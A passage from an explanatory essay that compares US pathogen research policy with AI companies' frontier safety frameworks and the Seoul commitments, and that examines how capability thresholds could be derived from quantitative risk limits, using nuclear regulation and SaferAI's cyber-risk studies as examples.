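
The reviewers also have to predict what would happen in people. Suppose both accept the 39% figure, but one puts the chance that such a variant could cause a pandemic at 25% and the other puts it at 1%. Their overall estimates would be about 10% and 0.4%. They can't settle the question by exposing people to the virus, and even an experiment in ferrets would require creating the virus that the rule is meant to control.

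Reviewers who agreed that the probability was 0.4% might still disagree about whether it was trivial. A researcher might ignore a 0.4% chance that an experiment fails, but a 0.4% chance of creating a virus that could kill millions is much more serious. A reviewer who considers harm as well as likelihood would therefore count a lower probability as "non-trivial" when the possible harm is greater, while one who considers only likelihood would not.

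### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that required agencies to revise or replace it. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function", meaning research that makes a biological agent more dangerous.

NIH officials soon disagreed about which projects to suspend. Staff listed projects that might meet the definition, then removed some they judged did not. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said the staff had "inappropriately made an assessment" and that its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had ordered them to submit the full list. Memoli's decision added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had deemed safe, according to Treatment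 Action Group, an advocacy organisation citing *The Washington Post*.

About half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and the 2024 policy, which used risk group 3 to select organisms, explicitly excluded the bacterium that causes it. The staff selected projects that they thought met the definition, while Memoli, one of their leaders, wanted to include every project that might.

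The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, well after the order's deadline. It describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making an organism more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The policy applies to any biological agent, including those that harm only crops or animals.

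If research could "potentially" produce one of these outcomes, an independent body must first check that it does not meet the definition of banned research. The policy explains "potential" in almost the same words that the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated", but it doesn't define "substantial risk". In the bird flu example, a reviewer who estimated a 10% chance of a dangerous variant could plausibly choose either a ban or a review. The policy is labelled "risk-based" but sets no numerical limit on risk. It still defines dangerous research by its outcomes, and reviewers then judge how likely and how harmful those outcomes are.

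ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* presents the result as "a single, clear standard" in place of several complex and subjective policies. But Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu.

The policy improves the checks on researchers' own judgements. Researchers must state in writing whether their work meets either definition, and the independent body may audit up to 25% of the negative statements each year. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

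NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects paused until NIH has issued guidance and the independent body exists. The deadline for setting up the body was 18 October 2026. The policy allows 120 days for the guidance in one section and 180 in another, so the guidance is due either on 17 November 2026 or in mid-January 2027. The Select Agent rules remain in force alongside the policy.

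### Lists and properties in rules for AI

A rule for AI could likewise name particular models or define the properties that make a model dangerous. Anyone can check whether a model is on a list, but the list would need updating whenever a developer released or modified a model. A capability threshold, such as one for help with biological weapons, applies to a new model as soon as it exists, but someone has to work out whether the model meets it.

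AI developers have one advantage over virologists, because they can test a finished model before releasing it. Before training a model, they still have to predict what it will be able to do and what people will manage to do with it afterwards. If they wait for test results before putting safeguards in place, a thief could steal the finished model's weights first.

The current biological policy does not ban purely computational research, even if the aim is to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous design in the laboratory. This is reasonable if laboratory work is the main obstacle, but it leaves the policy with little control over who can obtain the designs.

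Biosafety combines a simple classification with a judgement of risk. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels in 2023, tying stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. A regulator could set default safeguards for each class of model, then adjust them for the developer's release plans, much as a laboratory adjusts its precautions for the procedure. Because the developer would have an interest in arguing for weaker safeguards, an outsider should have to approve any reduction.

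Outsiders should also examine some of the models that developers say are below the threshold. A regulator that examines only the models companies report as dangerous won't know what it is missing, like the reviewers who saw four projects in seven years. Random audits like those in the 2026 policy would give it some idea. The consequences of crossing a threshold also need to be workable in an emergency, or officials may leave an obvious danger off the list, as they did with SARS-CoV-2.

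## The Seoul pledge to define intolerable risk

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the UK, sixteen AI developers promised to define for themselves how much risk from their most advanced models would be too much. In pathogen research, by contrast, American officials defined dangerous work and scientists had to apply that definition.

### What the companies promised

Signatories to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and also Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them.

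Each company promised to set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless adequately reduced. It would explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models were to the thresholds. It would also take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate. It would continue to develop or deploy a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards could achieve that, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

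A note at the end let companies define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting where people use the model, or other risk factors. The only condition was that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached them.

This freedom made the pledge much weaker, because the promise to stop depends on comparing residual risk with the threshold. If the threshold is a limit on risk, the company can simply estimate the risk that remains with safeguards in place and check whether it is below the limit.

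No such comparison is possible if the threshold is a capability, such as the ability to help half of non-experts make influenza virus. Checking customers' identities limits who can use that ability but doesn't remove it, so the model stays above the threshold. The company needs another test to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and it can choose that test too.

Most large developers use two tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes both. The first uses "enabling capability thresholds", which show that a model could cause extreme harm without further safeguards. The second is a judgement of whether the model is safe enough to release or train further once it has those safeguards. A company can therefore describe a capability in detail and still leave the acceptable level of risk vague.

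### What they published

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the three companies that had detailed policies before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind published its policy only four days before the pledge.

Four more companies later joined, making twenty signatories. The updated edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve had published frameworks by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had instead summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on devices.

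Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, and those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia did not. METR counted Meta among the nine, although Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the capabilities that could cause them. METR's survey had no category for numerical risk estimates, so it doesn't show how many companies used them.

Nine of the surveyed frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. The pledge covered both, but only six frameworks did: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Anthropic withdrew its unilateral commitment to pause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

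xAI took a different approach and set numerical limits on how its models behave. Under its August 2025 framework, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This mainly measures how well the model refuses, so it is closer to a threshold based on safeguards than one based on capability. It is easy to check, but it says little about risk. If a model answered 5% of such questions and each attempt were independent, someone who asked 14 times would have about an even chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 0.51). The harm would then depend on how useful the answer was and what the person did with it.

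### Meta, Google DeepMind and G42

In April 2026, Meta replaced its original framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which starts with catastrophic outcomes the company wants to prevent, such as the spread of known biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skills. For each outcome, Meta describes threat scenarios that could lead to it. In one, "small cells of low or moderate skill actors" become able to carry out complex laboratory work. Meta then lists capabilities that would help, such as graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, and tests for them.

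A model reaches Meta's "high" threshold if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario. It reaches "critical" if merely continuing to develop it could do so, or if deploying it could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned setting. Meta assigns the level before it applies safeguards, and may then release the model only if those safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

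Google DeepMind bases its thresholds on capabilities, but its definitions also refer to harm. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The level for cyberattacks has similar wording, and the company has an exploratory level for models that manipulate people.

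Expected harm depends on how many people would try an attack and how often they would succeed, so Google DeepMind can't establish from a capability test alone that a model has reached this level. It uses what it calls reference scenarios to do so. The definition of the level gives no number for "severe". Version 3.1 also added a lower level, for models that create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm".

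G42's framework is less precise. In the text that METR quotes, its biology threshold is the point where a model's capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats". Read literally, that would cover a model that offers no more help than a good textbook. G42 also gives a more useful example, a model that enables "an individual with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon. The framework calls for "substantially enhanced safeguards" once a model crosses the threshold.

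A model that substantially helped small groups of amateurs make a known biological weapon would reach Meta's high threshold and G42's threshold. It would reach Google DeepMind's critical level if the company judged that the added expected harm was severe. All three companies could still release it with safeguards.

The frameworks differ more if a rival has already released an equally capable model with few safeguards. Google DeepMind may consider this when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, because its own release would probably add little risk. When choosing catastrophic outcomes, Meta uses as its baseline what is possible with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", so a rival's release doesn't change that baseline. This seems to be a change from Meta's earlier framework, since the Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that its baseline included other frontier models.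 Meta's approach protects better against the gradual build-up of risk that Ziosi and colleagues warn about.

### Whether an intolerable risk means stopping

The pledge called a severe risk intolerable only if a company had not adequately reduced it. A model that crosses a capability threshold may therefore need new safeguards without posing an intolerable risk. The industry uses the term "threshold" in roughly this way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) defines thresholds as predefined notions of risk that indicate when "additional action is warranted".

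Google DeepMind's framework makes the distinction clearest. If a model has not reached any of the levels, the company considers the risk acceptable. If it has reached one for misuse, the company still considers the risk acceptable as long as safeguards reduce it enough and the model's weights are secure enough. The company considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other models can do, and how often people have misused similar ones. It admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

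The requirement to reduce misuse risk through deployment safeguards applies only before an external release. The company can keep developing a model that has passed a critical level if security is adequate. It can even decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Such a decision might be reasonable, but an outsider couldn't predict it even if they knew the model's exact capabilities.

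In its earlier *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promised "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. The new framework omits those words from the corresponding sentence, and the action for a critical model is now "Develop with Mitigations". Meta still says development may proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

Under the new definition, a model can be critical because Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned setting, yet Meta may then deploy it only with safeguards that do reduce the risk. Meta could meet this condition by changing the setting, for example by keeping the weights private instead of publishing them. If no setting is safe enough, Meta can meet the condition only by withholding the model.

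### What governments promised

The day after the companies made their pledge, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds of their own. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers planned to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. Their two main examples were helping non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight.

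In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, explained how the two promises differed. Companies would set "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work together on thresholds "where risks become severe". A severe risk calls for safeguards but isn't necessarily a reason to withhold a model. The companies therefore still decided when to stop, and they would lose money by stopping.

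The governments' promise was also looser than the companies'. Ministers stated only "the ambition" of developing proposals before the Paris summit. China took part in the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministers' statement. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted that the statement lacked specifics, and quoted METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who called international agreement on red lines "vital".

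The Paris summit's closing declaration set no thresholds for severe risk, and neither the UK nor the United States signed it.

Some lawmakers have since included thresholds in their rules. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, asks developers to define measurable levels of risk based on capabilities, and lets them add risk estimates. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. In both cases, the developer still chooses where to set the threshold.

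### The Berkeley recommendations

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tried to fill this gap as the deadline arrived. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposed thresholds for eight kinds of risk. Four are common in company frameworks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, models that act without human control, and deception. The others are manipulation, toxic content, discrimination and economic disruption.

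For weapons, the researchers propose that a model crosses the threshold when it is "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet and technical manuals for planning or carrying out an attack. They define "substantial" as more than merely detectable, partly because treating a tiny but measurable improvement as intolerable would discourage companies from running sensitive tests.

They recommend a wide margin of safety, with thresholds set where a risk becomes substantial, before it becomes severe. If a company plans to publish a model's weights, it might set the threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. Some thresholds should apply regardless of safeguards, because users can get around refusals with jailbreaks or remove them by fine-tuning. This would prevent a company from using weak safeguards to justify releasing a very dangerous model.

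The researchers also suggest that, when test results are uncertain, a developer can compare the threshold with either its best estimate of how much a model helps or the top of the statistical range around that estimate. Suppose the threshold is a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of people who complete a dangerous task. In a trial with 100 people in each group, 10% succeed without the model and 15% succeed with it. The best estimate is a rise of five points, with a 95% range from about −4 to 14 points, so the model passes if the developer uses the best estimate and fails if it uses the top of the range.

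Raman and colleagues advise a larger trial in such cases. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would narrow to about 2 to 8 points, and the model would pass by either method. Using the top of the range gives a developer a reason to run larger trials, while using the best estimate lets the developer benefit from a small, inconclusive trial.

The proposals for other risks are much harder to apply. AI crosses the threshold for economic disruption if it can displace "a substantial number of jobs" without measures such as a basic income, leaving large groups of people in poverty. Whether that happens depends on government policy at least as much as on the model. A model crosses one threshold for toxic content if it complies with requests to generate illegal material, which could apply to far less powerful models than a threshold for biological weapons would. A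 developer can't sensibly respond to all of these thresholds in the same way.

The researchers call intolerable risks "absolute", meaning that no benefit could justify them, but say that crossing one of their thresholds may only require stronger precautions, not an immediate halt. For example, a novice's access to knowledge about weapons might be tolerable if the materials were impossible to get. The researchers set the threshold early because nobody can reliably estimate how likely a novice is to get them.

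They do not draw explicit red lines, and some of their examples contain placeholders such as "x%" instead of numbers. They argue that efforts to set risk limits "cannot be left to industry actors alone", and cite a survey in which 51–78% of experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

### Outside reviews and the companies' reply

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, compared the 2025 versions of five company frameworks with the EU's Code of Practice. One criterion was whether a company had set clear, measurable limits on acceptable risk, justified them and allowed a margin for error. Another was whether it had connected each warning sign, such as a dangerous capability, to a specific safeguard and a way to check that the safeguard worked.

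The reviewers found that the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta mostly described in words how harm might happen, without giving numbers. Anthropic and OpenAI had not explained how they arrived at their thresholds, although the Seoul pledge called for this. Google DeepMind did better on safeguards, because it matched each misuse level with a recommended level of security. xAI had numerical limits, but had not tied them to any particular threat or safeguard.

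The reviewers found no public safety framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Of the three, only Z.ai had signed the pledge.

The companies reply that they can't yet estimate risk well enough to set numerical limits. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nuclear engineers can often use records of how frequently components have failed. AI developers have no comparable history of catastrophes, so they often rely on expert estimates. Many of the harms would also be deliberate, and attackers, unlike faulty components, adapt to safeguards. Microsoft, which defines its thresholds in words, says this offers "important flexibility" while understanding of the risks is still developing.

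The enormous range around Righetti's estimate of deaths from AI-assisted epidemics is one piece of good evidence for this. Raman and colleagues, who want more use of risk estimates, acknowledge that such estimates may give a very broad range instead of a clear line.

Capability thresholds still require a company to estimate risk, even if nobody writes down a number. Google DeepMind has to judge whether a model would add "expected harm at severe scale", and then whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. If it published the range of its estimates and the assumptions behind them, outsiders could see whether it had, for example, assumed that very few people would attempt an attack. It could do this without basing the release decision on the estimates alone.

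Severity is also easier to specify in a limit than likelihood. The Forum says that companies' frameworks focus on harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. It also cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classifies more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic. A company could adopt a figure like that now and give a rough range for the probability.

How high a probability to accept depends on values as well as evidence. The Forum partly agrees with the Berkeley researchers on this. It says companies can be open about their thresholds, but that deciding which risks are worth the benefits requires public debate and "appropriate governance structures".

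## Deriving capability thresholds from a risk limit

After a company or government decides how much risk to accept, someone has to work out how capable a model can be before it needs safeguards. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed deriving these capability thresholds from the risk limit. Developers would then base most decisions on capability tests, whose results are less uncertain than estimates of harm.

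### From the limit to the threshold

The procedure starts with the limit, which has to specify the type of harm, the period and the place. A limit that covers several dangers should be higher than a limit for one of them. American regulators used to allow rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same.

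Regulators in other industries have set risk limits by looking at the risks people accept in everyday life, by copying another industry or, less often, by weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied, but the limits they could copy differ widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

The developer then builds risk models, which describe the steps from a capability to a harm. Ideally these would cover every route to harm, but nobody can list them all for a general-purpose technology, so the developer would start with a few important scenarios. It uses the risk models to find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and sets the capability threshold there. The risk models also help it identify safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit.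 The developer then tests each new AI model and applies those safeguards to any that cross the threshold.

Koessler and colleagues want the risk limit to inform these decisions, not determine them, because risk estimates are still too unreliable to follow strictly. If the estimates suggest that a capability threshold is too high, the company might still keep it because the capability has large benefits or because there are good reasons to distrust the estimates. Expert judgement and engineering principles, such as using several layers of protection, would also influence where the company sets the threshold.

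They also see a more direct use for the limit, as a check on capability thresholds that are poorly set or out of date. If a model's estimated risk exceeded the limit, the company might have to test the model more thoroughly or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release.

This leaves companies a lot of discretion. A company that wants to release a model can nearly always find benefits to cite or flaws in a risk estimate. A duty to notify a regulator would at least force it to explain its decision to someone with no stake in the release.

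### A worked example

Suppose that 20 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and that each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. If a regulator allows AI to add at most 0.01 successes a year, or one every century, the total may rise to 0.03. A model may therefore multiply each group's chance of success by at most 0.03 ÷ 0.02 = 1.5. This factor is the capability threshold, expressed as uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than without it.

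Safeguards raise the tolerable uplift, because they block some of the added successes. The general formula is:

tolerable uplift = 1 + L ÷ (N × p × (1 − s))

Here L is the limit on added successes per year, N is the number of groups, p is each group's chance of success without AI, and s is the share of added successes that safeguards block. With L at 0.01 and p at 0.1%, the threshold varies as follows:

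| Groups per year | Added successes blocked | Tolerable uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 6 times |
| 20 | none | 1.5 times |
| 200 | none | 1.05 times |
| 20 | 80% | 3.5 times |
| 20 | 90% | 6 times |
| 200 | 90% | 1.5 times |

The threshold of 1.5 times comes entirely from assumptions about attackers and safeguards, although it looks like a technical statement about a model. If intelligence agencies can't tell whether there are 2 groups or 200, the right threshold could be anywhere from 6 times (for 2 groups) to 1.05 times (for 200). The procedure moves this uncertainty from the release decision to an earlier stage, where fewer people will notice it. Once the company has published "1.5 times" as its threshold, a reader can't tell that the number of groups was a guess.

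The example also assumes that AI doesn't attract new attackers. If ten more groups tried because of the model's reputation, they would add 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 successes a year and use up the whole allowance, even if the model gave nobody any real help.

The developer also could not measure the uplift directly. An ordinary trial would need nearly 80,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 0.1% to 0.15%. In practice, the developer would test easier tasks and estimate what the results mean for a whole attack, so the capability side of the comparison also involves a judgement about risk.

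A cautious developer could plan for 200 terrorist groups, but almost any useful model might pass the resulting threshold of 1.05 times. The developer would then need safeguards for nearly every release, and safety would depend on how well they worked. That may be reasonable, since a developer can test its own safeguards much more easily than it can estimate the number of terrorist groups.

### The case for a limit

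Koessler and colleagues give five arguments for risk limits. The most important is that a limit directly concerns harm to society, whereas a capability threshold chosen without one may restrict an ability that is harmless. This advantage depends on the quality of the risk model, because a limit does not protect against harms that the model leaves out.

A limit also helps a company treat different dangers consistently. A company that measures both cyberattacks and biological attacks in expected deaths can hold them to the same standard. If separate teams choose the capability thresholds for each field, the company may accept far more risk in one than in the other. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a company could get this benefit from risk estimates without setting a limit.

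But a company can produce an estimate and then ignore it. Their third argument is that a limit connects the estimate to a decision. The connection is weaker if, as they advise, the limit is only one consideration among several.

The fourth argument is that committing to a limit in advance prevents a company from choosing a more convenient one later. Once a company has a finished model, it has strong incentives to conclude that the model's risk is acceptable, however high it is.

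A risk limit also leaves companies free to find better or cheaper safeguards, so regulators don't have to prescribe current methods for future models. But regulators need enough expertise to check each company's risk estimates, and may have to produce their own.

### Objections and replies

Fixing the risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to justify a model by raising the limit, but gives the company more reason to change the estimates used to derive the capability threshold. In the worked example, suppose tests show that a new model doubles each group's chance of success, which is above the threshold of 1.5 times. If the company lowers its estimate of the number of groups from 20 to 10, the threshold rises to 2 times and the model passes. Few outsiders could show that the lower estimate was wrong.

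Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require companies to use a larger and more diverse set of assessors, including outsiders. Companies could also divide the risk into stages and give each to a different assessor, so that nobody can easily steer the total estimate. They could publish their assumptions along with the limit, before anyone has tested the model. A company could still revise the number of groups later, but it would have to explain what it had learned about them.

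The most serious objection, which the companies also raise, is that nobody can yet estimate these risks well. The worst events would be rare or new, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies and governments. Koessler and colleagues reply that better methods and records of near misses would help, and that decisions should rely on the estimates only as far as their quality allows. The difficulty of estimating risk is the main reason they recommend relying mainly on capability tests for now.

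Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its developers to foresee or answer for them all. The reply is that the law already deals with this problem, since causing a harm doesn't always make someone liable for it. Regulators would have to say which effects count toward the limit. Koessler and colleagues think a limit makes most sense for single events that cause large-scale harm, where no other company could be held responsible for a product it built on the model.

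The last objection is that people disagree about values, including how much to spend to save a life, how much weight to give future generations, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. But companies already make these choices whenever they release a model, usually without stating them. Koessler and colleagues see this disagreement as a reason to start the discussion early.

### Core damage as a stand-in for deaths

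Few industries use a risk limit to set other thresholds, but American nuclear regulation does. Under the health objectives of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the average yearly risk of dying soon after an accident should not exceed 5 in 10 million for people living within a mile of a plant. For people living within ten miles, the average yearly risk of a fatal cancer from an accident should not exceed 2 in a million.

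To check these objectives directly, engineers have to model how radioactive material would escape, where the wind would carry it, and how people would respond. For existing reactors, they can instead use two simpler measures. Core damage frequency should be no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the frequency of a large release soon after an accident begins should be no more than 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

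Dividing the health objectives by these frequencies gives the maximum risk of death per accident that the stand-ins assume. If core damage occurs once in 10,000 years, the cancer objective is met if an accident gives the average person within ten miles less than a 2% chance of a fatal cancer, because 0.0001 × 0.02 is 2 in a million. For early deaths within a mile, the limit is 5% per large early release. Engineers can compare both figures with detailed accident studies. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) gives the official derivations. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, notes that the stand-ins leave some margin below the safety goals.

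NRC guidance says the safety goals are for general use, "not to make specific licensing decisions". Koessler and colleagues draw a similar distinction between informing decisions and determining them. In 1996 the commission's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed making core damage frequency a fundamental goal, according to an NRC staff paper (NRC, 1998). A later NRC document records that the commissioners declined in 2000 to make preventing severe core damage a safety goal, so core damage remained a stand-in for harm to people.

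*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, by the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, describes how confidence in these estimates took time to build. The first systematic study of reactor risk appeared in 1975, drew intense criticism, and lost part of the NRC's support in 1979. But it had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such faults. Because the study stated its assumptions, critics could challenge them one at a time and later analysts could improve them.

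Even a good stand-in can miss a source of harm. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, objected that plant risk studies considered only damage to the reactor core and not the danger from used fuel in storage pools.

AI has no measure comparable to core damage frequency, which estimates how often an event close to the harm will happen. A capability score doesn't include likelihood. The closest equivalent for AI would be the number of successful attacks a year, which developers can't measure with a test. Nuclear engineers also have failure records and know how a reactor's parts connect, whereas AI developers have to predict what attackers will do as they adapt. Reactors also run for decades, but AI developers replace their models within months.

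### A pilot study with hacking puzzles

SaferAI has tried to link AI capabilities to risk for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes its approach, concludes that the connection is too complex for a direct formula. SaferAI instead asks experts to judge how a given test result would change each step of an attack. The nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement when it lacks data.

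The first trial, by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, covered one step of a cyberattack. In its scenario, a criminal group has used targeted emails to break into a large American company and now needs working malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at this step at 25% without AI. The researchers then showed cybersecurity experts five puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks. The fastest human team on each puzzle had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had an AI model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

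The estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of the time and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven experts provided estimates, and the researchers removed answers from two who had misunderstood the question. The estimates came from a single two-hour online workshop, which allowed 15 minutes for each puzzle.

The two groups of experts reached different views. Members of one reasoned that a model that solves hard puzzles would help many criminals a lot, because their skills are limited. Members of the other thought that success at isolated puzzles shows little about how much a model would help, because real malware development is messy.

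The same risk limit would trigger safeguards at very different levels of capability depending on which group of experts the developer believed. Suppose the limit allows an uplift of 1.5 times and only this step of the attack changes. The capability threshold is then the puzzle at which the chance of success reaches 37.5%. Three of the four experts in the first group put the chance above 37.5% for a 42-minute puzzle, while the two in the second group who assessed a two-hour puzzle both put it at 30%.

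Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind won't resolve the question. They recommend tests closer to real attacks, such as trials that compare people working with and without AI. RAND, an American research organisation, has since published such a study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026).

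### Nine models of cyberattack

SaferAI then extended the method to whole attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each, the expected yearly damage is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each essential step, such as getting into a network and moving through it, because the attacker must complete them all.

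The researchers first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, then how it would change with a model that could solve particular tasks in Cybench or in BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. A computer simulation drew thousands of values from the experts' ranges and combined them to produce an average and a spread of possible damage for each scenario.

This takes a lot of expert time. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, each had to provide about 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers.

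The AI models of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios, so a test that measures only whether attacks succeed would miss much of the change.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. With the same risk limit, a developer that relied on the simulated experts could therefore set a much more lenient capability threshold than one that relied on the humans.

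The human experts also varied. One estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for every capability level. For the most capable models, the experts' estimates included a small chance of very high damage, which pulled the average above the middle half of the range. A limit on average damage would therefore depend heavily on the unlikely outcomes that the experts found hardest to judge.

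Some results probably reflect the method more than real-world risk. Expected damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which alone would have lowered the average. The phishing result, the largest, relied on coding and hacking tests because the researchers had no suitable test of a model's ability to deceive people.

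The models estimate risk before safeguards, because they assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. Murray and colleagues criticise capability thresholds because nobody can tell how much the required safeguards reduce risk, but their own estimates don't yet show this either. They suggest adding a factor for how often attackers get past the safeguards, and advise against using the current estimates to make decisions.

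A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that experts would give better estimates if researchers simply asked them for the expected yearly damage, because multiplying narrow estimates leaves out important reactions. For example, criminals may rush into a type of attack once it becomes profitable, and victims may then spend more on defence.

The SaferAI team replied that experts find narrow questions easier and may imagine different scenarios when answering broad ones. The team agreed that the models' biggest drawback was probably their failure to capture such reactions, and hoped to use both methods in future. The detailed model has a clear advantage for setting capability thresholds because it shows which ability to test. A direct estimate of total damage could then show whether the detailed model had left out something large.

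### Successors in 2026

Several projects have tried to make such models cheaper to build or more precise. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests whether panels of language models can replace human panels, partly by asking the language models to predict benchmark results that researchers can check. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes how to turn verbal thresholds into numerical ones using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on other events.

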